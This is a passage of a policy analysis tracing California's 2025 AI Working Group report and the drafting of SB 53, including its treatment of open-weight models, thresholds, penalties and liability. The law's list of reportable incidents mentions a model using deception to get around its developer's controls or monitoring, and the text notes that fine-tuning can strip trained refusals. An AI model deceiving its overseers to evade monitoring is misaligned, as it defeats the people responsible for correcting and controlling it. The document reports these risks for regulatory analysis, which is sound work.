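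The group released a draft on 18 March 2025 and took comments until 8 April. It received more than 60 submissions, and academia, business and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them.

### Trust but verify

The group called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that developers understand their models better than anyone else, so the state should have them publish what they know and make sure others can test it.

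The group started with public disclosure and named five subjects:

- how a developer obtained its training data
- what risks it found and what it did about them
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft
- how it and others tested the model before deployment
- how people use the model afterwards

The group generally preferred publication to confidential filings, because journalists, researchers and citizens often notice harms before the government does. It accepted that some commercial secrets should go only to the state.

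The group then recommended assessment by people the developer does not pay. Many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks losing access or being sued. The group proposed a safe harbor, which would give good-faith testers the kind of legal protection that computer security researchers already have. This would help most with closed models, because no company can cut off a researcher running a downloaded copy of an open one. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a civil liberties group's response to the draft, pointed out that outsiders also need access before a model's release, which only the developer can give.

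Whistleblower protections help people report what developers choose not to publish. Most such laws protect employees who report violations of the law. A company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not have broken any law, so the group suggested that legislators consider protecting reports of such releases too. It left open whether the protections should cover contractors.

After a model's release, the state would collect reports of harm, as federal agencies do for vaccines and air travel. Developers would have to report certain incidents, and users could report them voluntarily. The group advised starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms, since agencies that receive too many reports miss the important ones.

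Finally, legislators should be able to revise the thresholds that determine which developers must meet these requirements. None of these steps lets the state block a release or depends on a developer keeping control of its model.

### Which developers a law should cover

The group compared four kinds of threshold.

| Threshold | Example | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Spares small companies | Misses small companies with powerful models |
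| Cost | Training computation | Developers can estimate it before training | Says little about how people will use the model |
| The model | Results on tests for dangerous abilities | Closest to the risk of misuse | Nobody knows the result until after training, and experts disagree about the tests |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Closest to the risk of widespread harm | Nobody knows it until after deployment |

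The Working Group advised against general thresholds based on characteristics of the developer, such as headcount. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small organization could build a very influential model, while a headcount test might cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

The group was more divided about computation. Methods for measuring it are fairly well established, and the companies that run data centers may be able to verify a developer's figure. But algorithms keep improving, so a model of a given ability takes less computation each year. Developers were also moving computation from training to use, letting a finished model work longer on each question. A developer can also train a model on a stronger one's outputs, a method called distillation, which makes it unclear whose computation to count.

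The group concluded that legislators should not use training computation alone, though it may work as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. The group had compared computation only with other measures of cost, such as dataset size, so Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, overstated the finding when it reported that training computation might be the "most attractive option" for policymakers.

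This partly supported Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 judged models by their size. The group described the bill's threshold as $100 million in training costs, although SB 1047 also required 10^26 operations. The group classified both as cost thresholds, so combining them did not bring the bill much closer to measuring risk.

An impact threshold would be hard to apply to open-weight models. The group noted that developers of these models may not know how many people use them, and suggested that someone else might have to monitor the market.

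### What the final report says about open models

The main discussion of open models is a single paragraph in the transparency chapter, where Bommasani and colleagues wrote that such models are often good for innovation, competition, privacy and science, but may be easier for malicious people to misuse. They distinguished openness from transparency, because a developer can publish a model's weights and reveal nothing about its training data. Still, outsiders can study a model more closely when they have its weights, and open-weight developers scored higher on the transparency index on average, especially for disclosing how they built their models.

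The paragraph ends with the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open models from its transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk. The group did not say whether California should do the same.

The group made one practical allowance for open models. Their developers are poorly placed to track how people use them, so the group suggested collecting usage data from the companies that host the models. A site such as Hugging Face could publish download counts, and a company that runs models for customers could report how many requests it handles. This would place a new reporting duty on the businesses that distribute open models instead of on the developers, who could not perform it.

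The Working Group addressed modified models in a two-sentence footnote. It wrote that policymakers may want to set different obligations for the original developer and for someone who changes the model later, and that addressing modified versions is essential to keeping regulation proportionate. SB 1047's drafters had spent months working out where to divide those obligations. The group did not propose a dividing line or say who should be responsible for harm done with a modified copy.

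The debate over open weights also affected the group's general approach to risk. It told policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people already face from older technologies such as search engines. For this idea it cited three works on open models, which were NTIA's 2024 report and two papers that Bommasani and Liang had co-written. Stanford HAI, the institute Li co-directs, described one of the arguments behind these works, which concerned an October 2023 study by MIT researchers. They examined what a malicious user could learn from open models about causing a pandemic, and in effect recommended banning open release. Under a marginal-risk test, the result depends on whether the same person could have found that information anyway. An open model would pass if it only repeated what is in the library, but not if it gave an amateur real new help.

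The final report cites growing evidence that AI models could help people create biological threats. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and the company expected its models would soon be able to help novices create known threats. These were closed models, but open ones were not far behind. The group did not say what a developer should do if an open-weight model reached that level, and it wrote nothing about full shutdown or withdrawing published weights. The report therefore supported neither the open-source advocates' claim that SB 1047's shutdown rule was unworkable nor Wiener's defence of the rule.

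### What commenters asked for and what changed

The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* criticized the March draft for discussing open source only in the "narrow context of transparency". It asked the group to explicitly recommend open development as a way to address concerns about AI, and to favor incentives for publishing weights, research data and testing methods. It also warned against making developers "micromanage the downstream uses" of their models, which it described as incompatible with open source.

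Arnold and Bernardo (2025) offered a compromise in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the draft's thresholds and definitions. They considered current open-source systems clearly beneficial on balance, but thought that future ones might need oversight. Under their proposal, a law could exempt open-source developers by default. The state could later impose a restriction if it showed that open systems materially added to a specific risk, that milder rules would not be enough and that the restriction was narrow. This exemption would have answered much of the opposition to SB 1047.

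The final report contains neither the endorsement nor the exemption. According to its list of revisions, the group strengthened the discussion of openness "in relation to transparency", so the subject stayed in the same chapter, where the AI Alliance had considered it too confined. The group summarized comments on open and closed models under topics outside its scope, along with calls to regulate particular uses of AI, which had been Howard and Ng's main alternative to SB 1047.

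The group did act on other requests. It added a passage on the First Amendment, which the Center for Democracy & Technology had wanted because courts sometimes strike down laws that force companies to speak. It mentioned distillation and the difficulty of regulating modified models, both of which Arnold and Bernardo had raised. It also strengthened its criticism of relying on computation alone and added the recent evidence about biological risks.

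CalMatters reported in March that the draft already advised companies to disclose risks and vulnerabilities to developers making their own versions of the companies' models. The final report also says that a developer's safety disclosures help others in the supply chain adjust their own precautions. Both versions call on the original developer to inform the people who modify its model, whereas SB 1047 would have required the developer to take reasonable care against what those people might do.

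### The silence on liability

Weil and Arnold told the group that its draft barely discussed liability as a policy tool. They objected to a sentence suggesting that insurance could push companies to consider public safety, arguing that a company that cannot be sued has little reason to buy insurance. They proposed adding "clear liability rules" to the sentence, but the group did not change it.

They also asked for a warning against shielding AI companies from lawsuits in exchange for publishing information. The final report makes clear that its proposed safe harbor protects independent researchers and not developers, which prevents a misreading but isn't the warning they wanted. Elsewhere the group treated lawsuits mainly as a result of unclear rules, and argued that companies with good, well-documented safety practices would face fewer of them.

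Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, criticized the omission of liability. They feared that legislators would take it as a sign that Newsom would veto another liability bill. David Evan Harris had reviewed the draft. The group had received detailed advice on liability and published almost none of it, so it must have left the subject out deliberately, though it did not explain why.

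### Why open and closed developers can both disclose

By the time a developer releases a model, it has the information for four of the group's five disclosure topics, so it can publish that information whether or not it also publishes the weights. The fifth topic, how the model is used after release, requires monitoring, and for open models the group looked to hosting companies for that information.

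The Working Group recommended disclosure because, it said, the public knows too little about AI models and publicity encourages companies to behave better. It did not argue that open and closed developers can comply equally well, although it made most of the points needed for that argument. It observed that companies already produce much of the information for their own purposes, that open-weight developers tend to disclose more, and that these developers cannot easily track how their models are used.

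It also did not settle when disclosures should be due. The Center for Democracy & Technology had pointed out that most developers publish a safety document with a new model but later change the model through many small updates, so it suggested also requiring reports at regular intervals. This would mostly affect closed models, since a developer can change a hosted service without renaming it, while a downloaded file stays the same. If the reports had to cover how people used the model, however, an open-weight developer might have little to report.

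Incident reporting would be harder for open-weight developers, who may learn from the news that someone used their model in an attack. The group acknowledged that a company must be able to detect an incident before it can report one, but did not apply this point to open models. It also suggested that a developer that tested thoroughly before release and published a summary could be excused from mandatory reporting, which might have helped open-weight developers.

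### Expert reasoning or the critics' influence

The work behind the transparency recommendations began before the fight over SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues published the first edition of their transparency index in October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced the bill, and found that developers met an average of only 37 of its 100 criteria. Researchers who had already been documenting the industry's secrecy did not need Li or the open-source movement to persuade them to recommend disclosure.

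They knew the open-source case well. Bommasani, Liang, Song and Daniel Ho, another senior advisor, had written one of the papers behind the marginal-risk test with Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face. People with that background were unlikely to recommend duties that open-weight developers could not carry out. Newsom also knew, or could easily have found out, what Li thought of SB 1047 when he chose her. If he wanted a different approach from Wiener's, appointing her made one more likely, whatever arguments the group later heard.

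Supporters of SB 1047 also welcomed the draft, which makes it hard to see the report as simply the critics' work. Transformer, which had accused Newsom of caving to billionaires when he vetoed the bill, headlined its article on the draft *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*. CalMatters reported approval from Wiener, from a technology trade association and from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed SB 1047, though he wanted the draft to make more specific proposals. The AI Alliance had asked for much more than it got.

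The critics more plausibly influenced what the group left out. Li and the academics who signed the veto letter had objected to SB 1047's liability provisions and its burden on open models, and the final report recommends no new liability, no duty of reasonable care and no shutdown requirement. But Google and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 too, and a group advising Newsom had an obvious reason not to recommend what he had just vetoed. There is no public record of what Li, Gonzalez or Stoica argued for inside the group, so the case that its critics of SB 1047 kept liability out rests on their membership. The experts' earlier research explains most of what the group did recommend.

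## How SB 53 was drafted and narrowed in 2025

SB 53 already lacked SB 1047's most disputed duties months before the Working Group finished its report. Wiener introduced the new bill on 7 January 2025 and amended it on 27 February, according to LegiScan. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes the February text as largely a whistleblower bill for workers at AI companies, and says some safety advocates were disappointed that it had no reporting or auditing requirements. The Working Group published its draft report three weeks after the amendment.

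The bill was still modest in April. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes a version that protected employees who reported "critical risks" and set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 1047 had also proposed. It would not have required developers to shut models down, take reasonable care or take responsibility for modified copies. The Senate passed this version 37–0 on 28 May, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which had fought SB 1047, took no position on it.

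The experts' advice therefore can't explain why Wiener began without those duties. The veto is the obvious explanation, though he also told legislators that he had been waiting for the Working Group's report before adding more. The spring bill shows what he was willing to propose without the support of Newsom's experts, and he could still have restored the old duties in the summer.

### The July expansion

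On 8 July, Wiener turned SB 53 into a disclosure bill for "large developers", then defined as anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They would have to publish a safety and security protocol, publish a report with each new model, and tell the Attorney General about serious incidents within 15 days.

*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release Senator Scott Wiener issued the next day, credits the new provisions to the Working Group's recommendations. The bill's sponsors went further and matched four parts of the bill to passages in the group's report. But Wiener followed the report selectively, and more so as the summer went on.

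| What the Working Group recommended | SB 53 in July | SB 53 on 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Publish risks, safeguards and test results | Detailed protocol and reports | Simpler framework, with summaries of risk assessments |
| Publish how the developer obtained training data | No | No |
| Publish how people use the model | No | No |
| Have outsiders assess models | Yearly audits from 2030, added in committee | Developers describe their use of outside assessors |
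| Protect independent researchers from legal action | No | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on these risks |
| Collect reports of incidents | Developers must report, the public may | The same, for a narrower set of incidents |
| Keep thresholds easy to revise | The Attorney General could change them | A state department advises the legislature |

The bill probably left out training data because California already required developers of generative AI to post documentation about it, a requirement the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) notes. Neither Wiener nor the committees explained why the bill also left out usage data, which the Working Group had thought open-weight developers could not easily supply.

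The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, quoted the group's doubts about relying on computation to decide which developers the bill should cover. The committee then added a requirement that a large developer have more than $100 million in annual revenue, although the group had warned against tests based on the developer's size. The committee noted that Anthropic had used the same figure in a transparency proposal nine days earlier.

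The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection became more cautious in how it described SB 53. In July it wrote that the bill incorporated "major provisions and recommendations" from the Working Group, but by September it credited the bill with only "some of" the recommendations.

### What became of shutdown, reasonable care and liability

In July, Wiener stressed to the Assembly committee that liability was gone. "This is a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill," he said, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He called SB 1047 "a different approach" and said its safety testing requirement had provoked a big fight. He did not mention open-source developers or the difficulty of controlling downloaded copies.

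The July bill kept the idea of a duty of care only in its opening findings, which stated that safety would depend partly on large developers "taking due care" but imposed no legal obligation.

A weaker shutdown provision briefly returned in the committee's July amendments. They required a large developer to disclose whether it could promptly shut down the copies of its models that it owned and controlled, but did not require it to have that ability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the provision covered only those copies because open-weight models are outside the developer's control and "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance".

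This is the clearest sign in the 2025 documents that the open-source argument influenced SB 53's wording. The committee wrote the limit together with the new disclosure, so nobody outside the legislature needed to ask for it. The same committee had narrowed SB 1047's shutdown duty a year earlier after open-source developers complained, and it evidently remembered those complaints. Under Wiener's own text of 8 July, a developer's plans for monitoring and responding to incidents also covered only the models it controlled.

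Both limits had disappeared by 5 September. The revised bill required large developers to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. It dropped the wording written for open-weight developers, but they no longer needed that wording for shutdown because no developer had to make the shutdown disclosure.

After Newsom signed SB 53, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* listed SB 1047's full shutdown requirement first among the disputed provisions that the new law left out. It noted that critics had called the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. That accurately describes the 2024 debate, but it isn't evidence of Wiener's reasoning when he drafted SB 53.

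### Who asked for the September concessions

The committee's September analysis lists 13 ways Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It does not identify who raised each concern, and no item mentions open models. The July letters and testimony make it possible to trace many of the changes, including most of the five largest.

In July, the committee had added a requirement for yearly independent audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the bill advanced despite renewed objections from the technology industry. Ronak Daylami of the Chamber of Commerce told the hearing that nobody understood the technology better than its developers, and that the audit requirement would create a "cottage industry" without making anyone safer.

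Daylami also disputed the committee's comparison with New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill. The committee's analysis had cited the act's audits, but she said the version New York legislators passed had none. The September analysis dropped the comparison. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) shows that SB 53 still included audits on 20 August, so Wiener gave them up in the last weeks of the session. The trade groups' case against audits applied equally to open and closed developers.

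It is harder to find anyone who asked for the revenue threshold to rise from $100 million to $500 million. The higher figure appears in the 2 September text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), three days before the main amendments. In July, the Chamber of Commerce had complained that the bill applied based on a developer's size instead of a model's risk, and cited DeepSeek as a small company with powerful models. Raising the threshold exempted more such companies from the main duties, and the Chamber repeated its complaint in September.

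Wiener said he did not want to treat startups the same as Google, Meta or OpenAI. Such a distinction would benefit startups whether or not they published their weights. The July amendments imposed no duties on developers with less than $100 million in revenue, but the September text required every frontier developer to report critical incidents and publish a basic transparency report. An open-weight startup that trained a frontier model therefore had more duties under the narrowed September bill than under the July version.

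The July draft of SB 53 required a company that had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations to cover all its general-purpose models in its protocol, or explain why it had left some out. Robert Boykin of TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that this could regulate small tools just because a large company had made them. The Chamber made a similar complaint. By September, the bill's main duties applied only to models above that threshold.

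Of the five changes, this was probably the most useful to companies that publish weights. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with far less than 10^26 operations. If it had also trained a larger closed model, the July bill would have required it to include gpt-oss in its safety protocol or justify the omission. The September bill required neither. But TechNet and the Chamber based their arguments on risk and burden, and did not use open models as an example.

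An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust whom the law covered. The Chamber wrote that such decisions belonged to legislators and that the Attorney General should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to make them. Wiener replaced the power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which the legislature is free to ignore. The Chamber's written objection was about who should make law, but open-source developers also had reason to welcome the change, because Ng had worried in 2024 that an unelected board would lower SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold. Both versions of the SB 53 provision required officials to seek the views of "the open-source community".

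The September bill lowered SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but it also raised the maximum for minor violations. Under the July amendments, the $10 million figure applied only to a developer that repeatedly and knowingly broke the law in ways that put lives at risk. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody carried a penalty of at most $10,000, and a first offender could avoid paying by fixing the violation within 30 days. The September bill replaced these tiers with a single $1 million maximum, with penalties scaled to the severity of the violation.

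The maximum penalty for a late document thus rose a hundredfold, even if a court would be unlikely to impose it. The Chamber had asked for proportionate penalties and at least 60 days to correct mistakes. In September it complained that Wiener had proposed a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". Neither side connected penalties with open models.

Two smaller concessions closely match requests in the Chamber's July letter. The Chamber had asked Wiener to punish false statements only if they were intentional or reckless, and to exclude publicly available information from the definition of catastrophic risk. The September bill excused reasonable statements made in good faith and added the exclusion, for which SB 1047 already offered a model. Wiener went further than the Chamber had asked on whistleblowers. The Chamber had objected to counting contractors as employees but suggested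 a separate term covering both groups, whereas the September bill dropped contractors altogether.

### The request about modified models

The Chamber's letters also contained the closest thing to an open-source demand in the 2025 filings. In July it argued that developers of "both open-source and closed models" could not report incidents involving systems they did not control. It wanted the bill to state that a company that trains a model is not liable for other people's fine-tuning and is not the developer of the modified version.

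Wiener did not add that statement. In September the Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked again for a clause stating that a developer's obligations "do not extend to models that have been substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". They wanted the bill to explicitly recognize downstream developers and open-source models. LegiScan lists no amendments after 5 September, so the request failed.

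Other changes had made the bill less strict on this point. It now counted theft or unauthorized modification of weights as a reportable incident only if it resulted in death or injury. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed. But while legislators granted much of what the Chamber wanted on audits, definitions and false statements, they did not grant the request that mattered most to open-weight developers. This suggests that open-source objections were not driving the September negotiations.

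### Who took a position and who did not

The organizations that had led the open-source campaign against SB 1047 do not appear in the Senate Rules Committee's lists of supporters and opponents of SB 53, which the committee verified on 9 September. The missing organizations are Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the AI Alliance. Google and OpenAI are not listed either.

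Among trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The Chamber of Progress criticized a $100 million computing-cost threshold that the July bill did not contain.

At the hearing on 11 September, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener replied that he could not speak for them, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. The companies may have been content to let trade groups speak for them. Daylami said the Chamber represented both small and large businesses, and the Chamber acknowledged "competing viewpoints in industry" in its July letter. A company could also write to Newsom without registering a position with the legislature.

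The open-source groups' absence is simpler to explain. They had much less reason to campaign because SB 53 had never included the shutdown duty or the liability that they had fought in 2024. This fits the view that their earlier objections had worked, but these filings don't support crediting them with the September amendments. At the September hearing, Wiener praised companies for "open sourcing" large models, calling it "really important for innovation", but he was answering a question about criminals, not a complaint from open-source developers.

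Anthropic was the only leading AI developer on the Assembly committee's list of supporters. In its letter, it praised SB 53 for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" and argued that without the bill, companies might cut back their safety programs to compete. Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so the bill would require its rivals to do the same. The letter does not mention open-weight models.

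### Newsom, Congress and the companies' own promises

Wiener needed Newsom's signature more than the trade groups' approval. In July he told the committee that, given the veto, he had to make sure the administration was "going to be on board". Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, advised him to reread Newsom's veto message.

Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, later said that the last amendments came from negotiations with Newsom's administration and stakeholders, so the committee's phrase "opposition concerns" is incomplete. Billen also said that the changes brought the bill closer to the Working Group's recommendations. That may be true of the new duties for smaller developers, but the committee observed that the audit requirement deleted from the bill had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

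These negotiations took place in private. Letters and transcripts show what the Chamber and TechNet requested, but the administration did not have to put its requests in writing. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the law was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Some of that lobbying may have concerned open models without being recorded in the committee's files. The committee also warned that some groups had not had time to revise their positions after the amendments of 5 September, so its files were slightly out of date.

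Congress influenced the bill less directly. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Washington proposed a moratorium that would have largely stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. The US Senate removed it from President Trump's budget bill by a vote of 99–1, shortly before Wiener expanded SB 53. Wiener cited the episode as a reason to act, telling the committee that some in the industry had helped push the moratorium while Congress did nothing about AI.

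MultiState warned that Congress might try again to impose a moratorium, which gave Wiener a reason to write a law that companies could tolerate. One September provision, which fits that concern, let California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's incident reporting rules, if the federal standard was at least as strict. TechNet had argued in July that national coordination would suit incident reporting better. There is no direct evidence, though, that the threat of a moratorium led Wiener to drop any particular duty.

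AI companies' own promises better explain the bill's form. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to test their models and adopt safety protocols, and Senator Scott Wiener wrote in his July press release that SB 53 turned these voluntary commitments into law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, told the July hearing that companies would write and publish their own protocols under the bill and then have to follow them. Meta's commitment matters most for open models because the company was known for publishing its weights. It had already promised to do much of what Wiener wanted to require, so he could ask the same of every large developer without first settling who was responsible for downloaded copies.

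## What SB 53 requires when a developer releases model weights

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text Newsom signed, has no exemption or separate rules for open-weight models. A developer that publishes weights has the same duties as one that sells access to a chatbot. The law does not settle who is responsible for downloaded copies of a model.

Publishing weights triggers those duties because it counts as deploying a frontier model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Downloadable weights allow all four, while a hosted chatbot mostly allows use. The word "copying" suggests that the drafters were not thinking only of hosted services.

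Giving someone a model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a developer can send weights to an outside testing firm without publishing a report. A developer that called a public download a research release would struggle to show that evaluation was its main purpose, because anyone could use the weights for any purpose.

### What all frontier developers owe, and what large ones owe

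The law covers only foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It probably wouldn't cover an AI model built only to design proteins, regardless of how much computation was used to train it or whether its weights were public.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report, due by the time of release | Seven basic facts | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
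| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | The same for statements about following its framework |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
| Frontier AI framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
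| Internal use of models | None | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and notice of employees' rights | An anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The seven facts are the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of them concerns danger, and a developer can put them in the model card it publishes anyway. For an open-weight model, the restrictions would mostly be the terms of the licence.

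Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services:

- Death or injury resulting from unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
- Death or injury caused by loss of control of a frontier model.
- A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

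A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its safeguards before deploying. The company must follow its framework. If it promised not to publish the weights of any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and then published one, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. But the company chooses its own promises, and it can change them as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

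SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and the law firm Goodwin describes the penalty clause the same way. If a smaller frontier developer ignored its duties, for example by failing to produce a required report, the Attorney General could not seek a fine under SB 53. Employees could still sue the developer for retaliation.

SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to more models than the rest of the law. They protect employees who report catastrophic risks from any foundation model a frontier developer makes, including models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. OpenAI does not have to publish a transparency report for gpt-oss-120b, which is far below that threshold. But if an OpenAI employee responsible for managing such risks had reasonable cause to believe that an open-weight model of that size posed a catastrophic danger, the company could not lawfully punish the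 employee for telling the Attorney General.

### How the law avoids SB 1047's difficulties

Over the summer of 2024, Wiener and the Assembly committee added phrases such as "controlled by a developer" to SB 1047 because many of the bill's duties continued after a model's release. SB 53 needs no such phrases because it does not require anyone to be able to shut a model down, and it requires large developers to describe their security only for "unreleased model weights". Once a company publishes a model's weights, it has no further security measures to describe for them.

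SB 53 also has no category of covered model derivatives, so it has no clause like the one in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that accidentally left out cheap fine-tuning. The newer law identifies frontier developers by the computing power they used to train a model, and it has no rules for deciding which derived models still belong to the original developer.

The biggest difference from SB 1047 is that SB 53 neither imposes a duty of reasonable care nor bans releases that pose an unreasonable risk. Its opening findings still mention "due care", and Cal OES, the state's emergency office, repeats the remark beside its reporting portal on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But no operative section requires such care.

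Ordinary negligence law still applies, because SB 53 does not change existing remedies. *SB 53 FAQs*, a supporter's explanation of an earlier draft, says developers would be "no more liable than they would be under existing law". SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's rule against liability waivers, so the disclaimers in an open licence remain as enforceable as they were before.

Modified copies still matter when a large developer assesses the risk of publishing weights. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model would materially contribute to. Deployment includes making a model available for modification, so the developer should consider what people could foreseeably do after fine-tuning the weights. It has to summarize that assessment but doesn't have to prevent the harm.

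The ban on misleading statements gives this some force. Suppose a company's transparency report presented the model's trained refusals as its main protection against weapons misuse without mentioning that fine-tuning can remove them. The Attorney General could argue that the company had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law allows the defence that a statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but that would be hard to maintain for a weakness that developers know well.

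SB 53 mentions open source once, listing "the open-source community" among the groups whose views the California Department of Technology must consider in its yearly recommendations on the law's definitions. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invited anyone to submit comments before June 2026. The department can only advise the legislature, whereas SB 1047 would have given the open-source community a seat on a board that approved binding rules.

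### Five releases under both texts

SB 1047's coverage and penalties depended on what a model cost to train. *SB 53 FAQs* cites an estimate that a training run at the threshold of 10^26 operations would have cost $70 million in mid-2024, and the comparisons here use that price. At that rate, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to meet SB 1047's $100 million cost test. SB 53 has no cost test, so it covers some models that SB 1047 would not have covered.

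| Release | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A firm with $50 billion in revenue publishes weights trained with 3 × 10^26 operations | All developer duties; first penalty up to $21 million | All duties; up to $1 million per violation |
| A lab with $80 million in revenue publishes weights trained with 2 × 10^26 | All developer duties; first penalty up to $14 million | Basic report, incident reports and no misleading statements; no penalty |
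| A startup fine-tunes the $50 billion firm's model with 10^24 | No developer duties for the startup | Probably none for the startup |
| A firm adds 3 × 10^25 of its own to another company's model, trained with 9 × 10^25 | Probably no duties for either company | Depends on whose computation counts |
| A foreign developer publishes weights that Californians download | No clear territorial limit; hard to enforce | No clear territorial limit; hard to enforce |

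Both bills apply in full to the firm with $50 billion in annual revenue. SB 1047 would have required it to hire an auditor every year, build a way to shut down its own copies of the model, and judge before release whether the model or modified versions of it posed an unreasonable risk. If they did, it could not have published the weights. SB 53 requires the firm to publish a summary of its findings, but even if they are alarming, it can release the weights unless its own framework prevents it. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of the firm's revenue.

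Under SB 1047, the lab with $80 million in revenue would have had the same duties as the giant firm, and its first penalty could have exceeded a sixth of its annual revenue. Under SB 53, it does not have to carry out a risk assessment or publish one. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay written before the bill passed, objected that a model this large "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The objection is especially strong for open weights, because a small lab can publish a model that thousands of much bigger organizations then run.

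The revenue test also benefits developers that give their models away, since their revenue may stay below $500 million long after their models are in wide use. But the test counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer that came under a large company's control could become a large frontier developer without training a new model.

The startup's fine-tuning would cost about $700,000 and fall far below the computing and cost thresholds for becoming a developer under SB 1047. The startup's own computation is a hundredth of SB 53's threshold, so it has no duties under that law if only its own computation counts.

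The startup's work might also affect the reporting duties of the firm that published the original model. SB 53 requires a new transparency report before a developer deploys "a substantially modified version" of an existing model. *More on SB 53* pointed out that the bill did not specify who had to make the modification, and warned that a developer might have to update its report because of changes by a stranger, perhaps an anonymous one. It proposed one sentence to rule this out, but legislators did not add it.

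The warning is probably mistaken. The duty falls on a developer that deploys the modified version, and the original firm isn't deploying anything when the startup posts its own version. Still, legislators could easily have added the extra sentence, and it would have spared open-weight developers some worry.

### Whose computation counts

The firm that builds on another company's model presents a harder problem, because the total passes the threshold although neither company reached it alone:

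9 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

SB 1047 would probably have covered neither company. The original model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the bill's fine-tuning rule applied only to models already covered. Even if a court had added the two amounts, the combined cost would have been about $84 million, below the $100 million minimum.

SB 53's definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for "the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning or other material modification that a developer applies to a "preceding foundation model". By that count, the combined model is a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the firm itself used less than a third of that amount.

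On a cumulative reading, the computation the original company used to train the model counts toward the firm's total, so the firm becomes a frontier developer. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) thought the law seemed to require this reading. Curl's example was Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively and has more than $500 million in revenue. If Airbnb fine-tuned a sufficiently large Qwen model for customer service, it might have to publish a frontier AI framework. Curl also noted that Alibaba had not disclosed how much computation it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor California could calculate the total.

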